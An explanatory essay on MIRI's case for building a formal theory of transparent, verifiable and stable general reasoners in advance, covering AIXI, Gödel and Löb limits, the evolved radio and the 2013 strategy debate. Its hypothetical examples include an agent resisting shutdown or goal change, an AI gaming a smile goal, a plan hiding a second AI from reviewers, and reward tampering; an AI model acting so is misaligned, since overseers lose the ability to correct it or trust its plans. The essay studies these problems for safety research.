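# Can a formal theory of transparent, verifiable and stable general reasoners be built before the reasoners exist?

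## What would it mean to have a theory of general reasoners before building one?

From about 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley argued that mathematicians should work out how to inspect, verify and stabilise general reasoners before anyone builds them. A general reasoner is a system that can learn, infer and plan across many domains rather than perform one fixed task. MIRI wanted a formal theory, with definitions and theorems precise enough to prove or refute claims about a system. Whether such a theory counts as coming before the reasoner depends on which system is meant.

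The proposal took shape over about two years. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one participant says they changed their mind at the beginning of 2013, from favoring strategy research to favoring technical research. MIRI published posts on transparency and on mathematical proof in August and October of that year. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, then listed the open problems they thought researchers could already work on. In July 2015, the post *MIRI's Approach* explained how MIRI had chosen those problems. MIRI's research team then had three members.

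### The basic terms

An ordinary person is a familiar example of a general reasoner, able to plan a dinner, dispute an insurance bill and pick up a card game after watching two rounds. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could pursue its goal from any position on a chessboard but could do nothing else. MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* extends this description to define a general system as one that would achieve its goals in arbitrary surroundings, as Deep Blue did from arbitrary chess positions.

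Generality comes in degrees. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, define human-level generality as roughly the performance of a median person on most cognitive tasks. They judge that current models exceed people in many respects but are not yet general enough. A theory could therefore come too late for one system but still be ready before the next.

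A system is transparent if an inspector can find out what it represents and why it acts as it does. A bank that scores loan applications on a printed points table has a transparent procedure, since a rejected applicant can see which line led to her rejection. If an officer decides by hunch instead, she cannot find out why she was rejected, and perhaps the officer cannot either. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) ranked logical rules and decision trees among the more transparent methods, and artificial neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a mass of numerical weights, among the less transparent. MIRI had doubts about this ranking. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to read than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but MIRI left open whether that still holds at 100,000 of each, and how much of the apparent transparency comes from a good user interface.

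A system is verifiable if someone can establish a stated claim about its behaviour by proof or by a comparably strong argument. For example, opening the door of a microwave oven breaks the circuit, so anyone who reads the wiring diagram can conclude that a working oven will not heat with the door open, whatever dish is inside. No number of tests with different dishes could establish this. Formal verification, the strict version used for software and chips, is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid.

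Such a conclusion applies only to what the specification covers. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption scheme only if they could factor a large number. As MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) recounts, Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message. Rabin's proof was still correct, but his account of what an attacker could do had left out this trick.

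A system is stable if its goals and reliability persist when it learns, modifies itself or builds a successor, meaning a new agent or a changed version of itself. Charities face a similar problem, because the purpose written into the deed has to survive trustees whom the founders never met and who may rewrite every procedure. MIRI was willing to accept occasional errors in a self-modifying system's speech synthesis or object recognition, where some drift would do little harm, but it wanted strong assurance about the core decision-making, including the module that approves further modifications.

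### The two parts of a formal understanding

Tests show only that a system behaved well in the tests, so Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a formal understanding of why it would keep behaving well in use. They divided this understanding into knowing precisely what problem the system should solve and knowing why this particular system will solve it.

Sorting a list of names shows the difference between stating a problem and explaining why a solution works. A sorting program must return exactly the names it was given, in alphabetical order, and anyone can state that requirement before the program is written. Why a program meets the requirement depends on its method, so the argument for one that swaps neighbouring names when they are out of order is different from the argument for one that splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them.

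Soares and Fallenstein concluded that, for general reasoners, the second part must wait until practical systems exist, while the first is a theoretical problem that can already be studied. Solving it takes more than expressing what the designers want as a numerical score over outcomes and asking for the system with the best expected score. At a minimum, the theory must also specify which possible realities the expectation covers, how much weight each gets, and how to read a score off a given model of the world. Even a complete criterion of success would not be enough. A programmer who knows the definition of checkmate still needs the idea of a tree of possible moves to work out how to think about chess, even though nobody can build the full tree.

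MIRI made a related distinction between verification research and requirements research. Verification research is the search for ways to raise confidence that a complex system matches its specification. Requirements research is the attempt to describe what anyone should want from such a system, and to build toy models that have those properties. MIRI worked mostly on requirements, partly because hardly anyone else did.

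Soares and Fallenstein consider both parts essential, so the part that researchers can study in advance cannot by itself justify trust in any actual machine. But it can give engineers the standard for judging the machine later. Soares and Fallenstein argue that without this standard, engineers would have to judge working heuristics by intuition.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The best-known attempt at the first part goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 gave a general rule for prediction. A predictor receives a string of bits, one at a time, and must say what comes next. Solomonoff induction treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the source of the bits. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of hitting on it by tossing a fair coin ℓ times. The weight of a string x is then the sum

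M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

taken over all programs p whose output begins with x, and the probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0) divided by M(x). Suppose the bits so far are 010101. Suppose also that a program of 10 bits prints 01 for ever, and that a program of 20 bits prints 01 three times and after that only ones. Both fit the data. The shorter one weighs 2^10, or 1,024, times as much, so if these were the only candidates the odds on a 0 coming next would be 1,024 to 1. Should a 1 appear instead, the shorter program drops out for good.

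Short programs dominate the sum. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a deterministic program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, a result that Leike and Hutter cite in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). No computer can carry out the rule exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually print the string and which will run forever without printing it.

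AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an agent built on this rule. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is just a number. The hypotheses are now programs q that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards, again with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). AIXI keeps those that fit its history so far and follows the plan π that maximises

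Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(π, q),

where R(π, q) is the total future reward that π would collect if q were the true environment. A plan may make later actions depend on what the agent observes on the way. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the ingredients to old ideas: from Epicurus the advice to keep every hypothesis that fits, from Ockham the preference for simple ones, and from Richard Bellman the mathematics of choosing actions in sequence.

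An idealised reasoner is a mathematically defined agent with unlimited or unrealistic computing power, which researchers study to clarify a problem. AIXI is the standard example. It maximises Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, which real systems can only approximate.

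Whether AIXI is the most intelligent agent depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Different languages give different "universal" weightings, and some of them are terrible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward for ever. The agent then has no reason to depart from the policy, so it never finds out that the belief is false. Leike and Hutter also proved that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum intelligence when measured with a universal weighting other than its own, and that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable weighting.

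Solomonoff's set-up answers the three questions that the obvious attempt left open. The possible realities are all computable environments, simpler ones get more weight, and the score is success in predicting the next observation. But it places the predictor outside the world it predicts, with a single channel between them, and AIXI inherits this separation. A real machine is part of its environment, and the program that computes its thoughts runs there too. Soares and Fallenstein therefore counted the corresponding problem for an embedded agent as unsolved. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* used Solomonoff induction as a caution on this point. Capable thinkers had declared that it solved the problem of induction, but MIRI thought it did not quite do so. MIRI also thought that people are good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics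 without leaving something out.

### Problems that unlimited computing would not solve

MIRI used AIXI, which no real computer can run, as a reference point in a test for open problems. The test is whether anyone could write a program to solve the problem if computing power were unlimited. Some problems have a known solution that would take too much computation to run in practice. MIRI chose to work on problems that have no known solution even with unlimited computing power.

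Its example of the merely impractical kind is an indestructible box that shows pictures, poses questions about them and scores the answers. A programmer with unlimited computing power would know to write a bounded version of AIXI, which goes through all hypotheses about the box up to some level of complexity, discards those that disagree with what the box has done so far, and gives the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. The box has to be indestructible because the program searches every sequence of actions. If one sequence would break the box open and fix the score at its maximum, the program would very likely select it.

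If the score is replaced with a goal in the physical world, such as making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, the brute-force method fails even on a computer the size of Jupiter. It runs each hypothesis as a black box and reads off the predicted observations and score, with no way to locate carbon inside. To rank futures by their diamond content, the program needs a world model (the internal representation from which a system predicts what will happen) in which it can find carbon atoms and bonds, even after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. In 2015 MIRI knew of no way to write such a program.

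Failing the test shows that a concept is missing, but a working system may still be decades away after passing it. Claude Shannon described perfect chess by exhaustive search in 1950, 47 years before Deep Blue's victory. MIRI itself identified the controversial step in its method as the claim that solving problems of the second kind will help people design safer systems, whatever architecture those systems have.

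Nobody can run code written with this method, so errors that a crash would expose can go unnoticed. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a subtler failure, in which the simplification removes the difficulty being studied. Suppose an agent is building a successor and needs to know that the successor will keep the agent's current goals. Given unlimited computing, the agent might simulate the successor in full and observe what it does. But the simulating agent must be larger than the one it simulates, so this solution excludes every successor more capable than its maker, which is the kind the problem was meant to address.

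### Proof systems and Gödel's second theorem

To reason about a successor without simulating it, an agent could try to prove general statements about it. A formal proof system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and a set of rules for deriving new lines from earlier ones. A proof is a finite list of lines, each an axiom or the result of applying a rule, and a simple program can check it. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, can describe machines. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes, and note that some sentence of Peano arithmetic is true exactly when the ball comes out at the top. Formal proof is attractive for verification because a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, so long as the system is consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, made this point in a 2005 message that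 MIRI later reprinted.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, so its proofs are worthless. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that has a checkable list of axioms and is strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This casts no particular doubt on arithmetic. A stronger system can prove the consistency of a weaker one, but not its own. This limit becomes a problem when an agent that relies on proofs builds a successor that relies on the same proof system. To prove that the successor's reasoning is consistent, the agent would have to prove that its own is, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. A related result, Löb's theorem, makes the obstacle more severe.

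## Why would the theory have to come first?

Gödel's limit on proof would matter little if testing could provide the same assurance. People trust most software without proof because it has worked so far. Soares and Fallenstein argue that general reasoners smarter than people are different, and that certain theoretical insights must come before anyone designs one. Their argument has several steps, and some people accept only some of them.

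The participants in the October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy had already argued over many of these steps. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met with Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics postdoc at Stanford and later the head of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, so the wording is not always the speakers' own.

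### The limits of testing

A test gives evidence about how a system behaves under the conditions tested. Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If the next trial is of the same kind and nobody knows anything else about the system, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, puts the chance of a failure at 1 in 1,002. The true failure rate could be higher, since a system that fails three times in a thousand on average would still pass all 1,000 trials about one time in twenty. Neither figure applies if the next trial is of a different kind.

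A system can change the conditions it operates in by becoming more capable. If a cashier has never held the key to the safe, his employer can learn nothing from his clean record about what he would do with it. Soares and Fallenstein expect that superintelligent machines might carry out plans beyond their programmers' experience and imagination. The programmers could not have tested for situations that only such plans would create. MIRI therefore called extensive testing essential but not sufficient.

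### The evolved oscillator

Soares and Fallenstein's example of an unforeseen solution comes from an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a resistor and a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Paul Layzell wanted to find out whether an evolutionary search could produce an oscillator without capacitors. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports the result.

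The search used real hardware. Ten transistors sat in a grid of electronic switches, and a computer could set the switches to wire the transistors together in different ways. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the better designs of one generation to make the next, chose the settings. For each design, the computer set up the circuit, waited 5 milliseconds, took 20 readings over the next 2 milliseconds and calculated a score:

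score = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the 20 readings, f_target is 25 kilohertz and k is a constant. The fraction equals 1 when the frequency is perfectly steady and shrinks as the frequency varies more. The last factor is largest when the output is exactly at the target frequency. Signals at or below 60 hertz scored only a, so that mains hum would not be counted as oscillation.

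The *a* at the front rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave the search nothing to select.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On an oscilloscope, their output was a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, and that the waves stayed steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

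The real oscillators also had odd dependencies. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance expected in the physical circuit did not oscillate at all. Bird and Layzell found it hard to establish exactly how the real circuits worked.

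MIRI concluded that tests on a virtual circuit board that included only the features the designers considered relevant would never have revealed the radio. MIRI also wrote in its 2015 account that the search avoided the board's built-in capacitors, but Layzell had supplied none, because the purpose of the experiment was to do without them.

The experiment is good evidence that a search can use any physical feature that affects its score, whether or not the designers have thought of it. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the score plainly rewarded loud noise, an oscilloscope exposed the false oscillators, and the researchers lost nothing by finding out afterwards.

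### Failures that nobody can correct

The argument for theory first therefore also assumes that some failures cannot be corrected. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that existing AI systems could be corrected simply by shutting them down and changing their code. A system smarter than people might acquire new hardware, alter its own software or create other agents to act for it. It would also have a reason to resist correction, because switching it off or changing its goal would make it less likely to achieve its present one.

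Soares and Fallenstein expect that an agent penalized for deception would still have a reason to resist changes, and would look for ways to resist that fall outside the definition of deception. They want an agent that has no incentive to deceive. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky gave a small version of the problem. A machine's goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible, and a person reaches for its off switch. The problem is how to design the machine so that it does not put its hand in the way.

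Steinhardt first proposed a machine that maximises its score subject to the rule that it always shuts down when a certain light comes on. He agreed that this machine would still block a person's hand from reaching the switch. He thought the full problem was important but premature, because researchers would first have to work out how an agent can reason sensibly about a world that it is part of.

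### Why the theory might not arrive by itself

A special effort to develop the theory is needed only if ordinary AI research won't supply it in time. Soares and Fallenstein accept that theory has often come before application, but they note many cases where application came first. They worry that people might build a powerful system using a flawed method, without ever finding a better theory. For example, they consider it a mistake for an agent to judge an action only by what the action would cause, but they think an agent that reasons this way might still become smarter than people.

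Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed about how AI researchers work. Yudkowsky thought they first look for an algorithm that performs well and only then try to understand how it works. If that proves hard, they give up and use the algorithm anyway. Steinhardt thought the two activities alternate, since nobody can get a program to work without debugging it, and debugging requires some understanding. He also saw a strong incentive to work out how to give AI systems the right goals, even before any system surpasses people. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on this, Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that the same would be true in 30 years.

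AI itself might also develop the theory once it is capable enough. Soares and Fallenstein are happy to delegate much of the work to AI. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor at first. But as MIRI put it in 2015, it is difficult to trust an unreliable reasoner with the task of designing reliable reasoning. Someone who knows probability theory can ask an AI for better approximations to an ideal probabilistic reasoner and judge the answer against that ideal. Without the theory, they could only ask for good ways to revise their confidence in a claim, and would struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one. Judging the answer would be even harder if the AI had a reason to deceive its programmers.

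Soares and Fallenstein ask only for enough theory to build a minimal reliable general reasoner first. That reasoner could then do the rest of the research, provided that people can trust its results. Anyone who wants AI systems to do safety research now would have to check whether people can trust the results of those systems.

### Forecasts and judgements about risk

Most of these claims are empirical. Experiments can show whether searches produce unforeseen solutions and whether good behaviour continues under new conditions. The history of engineering provides some evidence on whether theory tends to be developed in time. Whether a very capable system would resist correction is also a factual question, but in 2014 nobody had such a system to examine.

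How much assurance to demand is a judgement about acceptable risk. Soares and Fallenstein reject testing combined with intuition because they think the stakes are so high. Someone could accept all their forecasts but expect less harm from a failure, and so settle for good tests. Muehlhauser had talked to people who expected AI to need weaker guarantees than engineers already demand of autopilots, which are far less powerful. Delegation also requires this judgement, since researchers can measure how often an AI makes mistakes but still have to decide how few are acceptable.

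Starting early is also a judgement call. Soares and Fallenstein admit that early research may prove irrelevant, but they consider that a smaller risk than being unprepared.

Steinhardt preferred a less dramatic argument for safety research. In a January 2014 conversation summarised by MIRI (2014), he said he would point to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. This argument requires no forecast about superintelligence, but it gives much less reason to put theory first, because people can usually repair an ordinary system after it fails.

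### Four filters for choosing problems

To decide which theory to work on, Soares and Fallenstein selected problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused and impossible to delegate safely to machines.

A tractable problem is concrete enough for researchers to make progress immediately. Requiring tractability ruled out most work on making particular systems safe, because nobody had a design to work on. It also partly explains MIRI's attention to the Löbian obstacle, which is that a consistent proof-based agent cannot prove its own kind of reasoning sound. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he did not think this was a big obstacle to AI, but he valued it as a problem well-defined enough for other people to start on.

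An uncrowded problem is one that few people are studying and that normal AI research may not solve. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out because many people were already studying it.

A focused problem is one whose solution would help people build safe systems in particular. This filter is harder to apply. Soares and Fallenstein concede that some of their own topics sound like general AI research. One is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed. Progress on these topics might make it easier to build any intelligent system, including an unsafe one. They reply that such progress would make safe systems markedly easier to design.

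People can leave problems such as computer vision to a capable machine, which could safely solve them later. But they first have to work out how to design an agent that tolerates its programmers' mistakes, since a machine that does not yet tolerate them cannot be trusted with the job. In 2015, MIRI shortened its criteria for choosing problems to tractable, uncrowded and critical. A problem was critical if people had to solve it themselves before they could safely hand it over to machines.

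Demanding tractable problems has its own risk, because the problems people can state most clearly may not be the ones that matter most. Steinhardt was much more excited about another question, whether an AI with unlimited computing power could learn a goal that nobody had written down for it. Yudkowsky replied that he could list other unsolved problems, but none as crisp as the Löbian obstacle. People have questioned ever since whether the programme's clearly stated problems have much to do with real machines.

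### Building safety in from the start

Yudkowsky had little hope of approaching an AI project 30 years later and handing over results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would have to take safety seriously from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose architecture is very different from that of a program written with as little design effort as possible. He guessed that the fastest route to general AI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms, which nobody would choose if safety came first.

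Steinhardt thought instead that the more research people do on technical safety, the later in a system's development they can add the results. Building safety in from the start requires the least research but the most outreach, because someone has to persuade the builders to do it. On this view, early research is still worth doing, since it gives builders more freedom to add safety later.

Amodei asked whether the requirement also applied to an AI's components. His hypothetical example was a vision system, built by Google with statistical methods, that was as good as the human visual cortex but whose internal workings were obscure. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put such a module in a safe AI, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and that the module only formed beliefs about the world. If a module produced mathematical proofs, he did not care how it found them, so long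 as it was not itself a hostile superintelligence that could escape.

Yudkowsky became nervous when an opaque process chose actions directly, for instance by mutating policies, running them in simulation and keeping whichever had worked best the last thousand times. If those policies also controlled how the AI modified itself, he thought it might take another 50 years of research to get anything useful out of the system safely. A design made for safety has places where any method will do. He thought someone who started with a large opaque system might reuse some of its parts but probably could not make the whole safe.

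He answers by applying the strict requirement only to the parts that choose actions and approve changes, so he assumes that a designer can separate those parts from the rest. Steinhardt, while making a different point, observed that the brain has no small core where it makes its decisions.

### Statistical guarantees under changed conditions

MIRI (2014) also published a summary of the disagreements, approved by all five participants. In it, Steinhardt holds that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee to hold exactly as stated. A thousand successful draws from a barrel whose contents do not change are good evidence about the next draw. The same guarantee does not cover a real-world trial that follows a thousand simulated ones, because they are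 not draws from the same barrel.

Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy. At first, it can produce smiles only by making people happy, and its programmers observe happiness 10,000 times in a row. Later it gains the ability to produce smiles directly and covers everything with smiley faces. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought its model of the world was very brittle. Yudkowsky answered that the AI had understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along and had achieved its goal both times, and that the programmers had misunderstood what the goal was.

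Steinhardt's second objection was that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Amodei similarly suspected that many potentially dangerous systems would make crippling mistakes first, so safety and competence would partly go together. Yudkowsky replied that safety requires a working system, but a system can work without being safe. A system with false beliefs makes bad predictions, which its intact parts can detect. If someone altered 10% of its goals, the other 90% would give it no reason to think anything was wrong.

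Steinhardt's objection is convincing for mistakes about the world, since those also make a system less effective. It does not rule out a system that copes well with change but pursues a goal that only resembled the intended one during the tests. Steinhardt and Amodei considered this implausible. Arguments about competence alone can't settle whether training produces such goals, but experiments could help.

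Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning, especially when it modifies itself, so that each change would not add its own independent chance of error. If every change had a 1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would have a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of surviving 100 changes. He did not want to replace statistics with proofs about the outside world, for which he thought standard formal logic was a poor fit.

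### Waiting for a better laboratory

Karnofsky agreed that someone would have to solve the philosophical problems, but he thought it strange to attempt them with pure theory. He put the odds of solving them without better AI tools at basically zero, and thought researchers would do better in a future laboratory where they could experiment on an actual AI. Yudkowsky answered that once the tools arrived, AI might develop too fast to leave any time for the work. He added that it was unclear whether anyone could build an AI that was both safe and extremely helpful with these problems.

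The participants discussed this disagreement using a hypothetical AI that would suggest plans, as Google Maps suggests routes, and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky imagined asking it to design a facility to cure malaria. The design includes a small second AI with an innocent label such as "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the explanation is too long for anyone to follow. Amodei expected that people could catch this by asking the AI for its predictions, since the future would eventually look different with the second AI than without it. Yudkowsky replied that the check would fail if someone had stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead, perhaps believing this made it safer.

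Amodei called the difficulty of transparency the "linchpin" of the debate. Yudkowsky agreed that if safe AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought.

### Developing safety and capability together

When Soares announced the agenda, one reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before building advanced systems. The reader thought safety and capability have to develop together, so an agenda that neither took part in capability work nor monitored it might need revision. The reader had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

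Soares agreed that a prototype would be immensely valuable. But nobody had a general one, and it might be some time before anyone did. He thought it imprudent to neglect safety until then, and gave the theory of computer chess as an example of useful work done without a capable machine. Another comment gave the example of bridges and aircraft, whose engineers knew the basic laws but still had to experiment, because materials and airflow behave in ways too complicated to derive from those laws. Soares accepted that experiments are needed before a theory, to show which questions to ask, and again afterwards, to deal with the complications. But he thought the systems of the time were too far from general intelligence for experiments on them to be of much use.

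That reply holds only while there is no relevant system to experiment on. Once one exists, the case for developing theory in advance has to rest on what might go wrong with its more capable successors.

Another objection was that there may be no theory to find. The human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, is a collection of rough methods that evolution assembled without any theory, and people's goals drift over time. On this view, a humanlike general intelligence with fixed goals might be a contradiction in terms. Soares accepted that people could probably build a general reasoner by combining such methods, but he expected its goals to be very hard to control. He also expected that there was a simpler way. Birds were once the only model for a flying machine, but people who understood the physics built aeroplanes, which fly faster and carry more, though they cannot heal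 or reproduce.

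## When has theory come before the machine?

MIRI ended its 2015 account by arguing that people forecast technology badly but have had reasonable success at laying theoretical foundations decades in advance when they tried hard enough. Its examples were Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who had a theory of computation before there were computers; Andrey Kolmogorov, who laid the foundations of probability theory; and Claude Shannon and his contemporaries, who did the same for computer chess. MIRI concluded that people can foresee problems of this kind and work on them without a general reasoner to experiment on.

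The list includes only successes, so it is good evidence that such work is possible but doesn't show how often such work fails. It also matters for MIRI's proposal how much the builders relied on the theory and how much they had to learn from the machine.

### Probability and causation

MIRI considered probability a particularly good analogy for its own work, because people who tried to make the idea precise had kept reaching contradictions. In a famous example published in 1889, Joseph Bertrand asked for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the disc.

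Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 resolved Bertrand's puzzle. Anyone who uses them must first list the possible outcomes and assign weights to sets of outcomes, so that the weights of separate sets add up and the total is 1. The puzzle then becomes three different questions, each with its own correct answer. MIRI argued that the resulting tools help with any design that has to manage uncertainty, however it works inside. The axioms came before the computers that now use probability, but gamblers and insurers had been calculating odds since the seventeenth century.

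MIRI had earlier used Judea Pearl's work on causation as a model of progress from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. Philosophers had disputed for centuries whether anyone could learn what causes what without doing experiments. In the 1990s, Pearl and others showed that it is sometimes possible, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. Suppose a lawn gets wet from rain or from a sprinkler on a timer. Rain and sprinkling are unrelated over the year, but on days when the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain almost certain. That pattern fits two separate causes of one effect, but not a chain in which rain wets the lawn and the wet lawn starts the sprinkler. The method assumes that no hidden factor drives several of the variables and that no two influences cancel exactly, and someone who knows the subject has to judge whether those assumptions hold.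 A correlation between only two variables never shows which is the cause. Pearl's work is good evidence that people can turn an old philosophical dispute into working mathematics, but weaker evidence about developing a theory before the machine exists, since he already had computers and data to try his methods on.

### Turing's universal machine

Turing was trying to settle whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement in a formal language is provable. To answer this question in logic, he had to define a mechanical procedure. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) described a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. His first example has four rules and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*,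 stresses that Turing was modelling a person writing on paper at a desk, not designing a computer.

Turing then showed that one universal machine can do the task of any other Turing machine. A machine's table of rules is a string of symbols, so it can be written on the universal machine's tape for the universal machine to read and follow. A phone relies on the same idea when it runs a newly downloaded program.

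Turing also proved that no machine can take a description of any machine whatever and correctly determine whether that machine will ever print a 0. The proof covers every digital computer built since, including designs he did not foresee, and it is why no tool can verify every program. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially if they write them with the proof in mind. This precedent is encouraging for MIRI in one way, because Turing established a fact about verification before anyone had a computer to verify, but the fact he established was a limit on what anyone can do.

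In his 1936 paper, Turing assumed an endless tape, a device that never misreads a symbol and as much time as the calculation needs. Twelve years later, on 21 June 1948, the Manchester Baby became the first electronic computer to run a program from its own memory, which held 32 numbers of 32 bits each. Much of the engineering effort went into the reliable memory that Turing had assumed. Frederic Williams and Tom Kilburn built the machine largely to test whether they could store bits as patches of charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube. The charge leaked away in a fraction of a second, so the circuits had to keep reading each bit and writing it back.

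Historians disagree about how much the builders of early computers owed to Turing. Konrad Zuse in Berlin and Howard Aiken at Harvard made programmable calculators without using his paper. John von Neumann gave the first explicit account of a stored-program computer in 1945. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi called the claim that the underlying idea was Turing's "simply ahistorical", and HuffPost's *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (2013) defends the claim against him. Thomas Haigh's *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014) separates the origins of computer science from those of the computer. If Haigh is right, Turing's theory came before the computer but did not make it possible. People would probably have built computers at about the same time without his paper, though they would have understood less about what the machines could and could not do.

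### Chess from Poe to learned evaluation

From 1769 onwards, audiences in Europe and America watched a mechanical figure in Turkish dress play chess and usually win. Edgar Allan Poe, in an 1836 essay collected in *The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*, argued that it could not be a pure machine. He admired Charles Babbage's calculating engine, but thought chess differed from arithmetic, where each step follows inevitably from the one before. "No one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other," he wrote. Even if the figure's own moves were fixed in advance, he argued, its opponent's free choices would upset them.

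Poe was right that the Turk had a human player hidden inside. But his argument fails because a machine does not have to fix its moves in advance. It can apply a rule that chooses a move from the current position, so the opponent's choice only changes the rule's input. Poe knew of Babbage's engine and reasoned carefully, but he had no concept of such a rule. MIRI used him to show how far someone without that concept is from being able to write a chess program.

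Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could in principle play chess perfectly. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its rules force every game to end. So every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, given perfect play on both sides. To find out which, the machine would list every possible move, every reply to each and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards from the results. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 1,000 combinations of one move by each side, and 40 such pairs of moves in a game. That makes 10^120 lines of play. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

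He therefore proposed to stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead. His formula counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth for each available move. The machine assumes that its opponent will make the most damaging reply. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to positions worth +1, −7 and −6 to White. White plays the first, even if another would score much higher after a blunder by Black. This rule of maximising the worst outcome is called minimax.

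Shannon borrowed the estimates in the formula from chess masters or guessed them, and he wrote that some experimental procedure should settle the weights. He also guessed wrong about the best way to search. A program that looked at every line three moves deep would have to evaluate about a billion positions and take over 16 minutes a move, so he expected much more from a program that followed only the promising lines but followed them further. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, most programmers agreed with him until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made exhaustive programs stronger. One of those algorithms stops checking replies to a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match. Its builders had spent years tuning its evaluation, which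 had thousands of terms, with help from chess masters.

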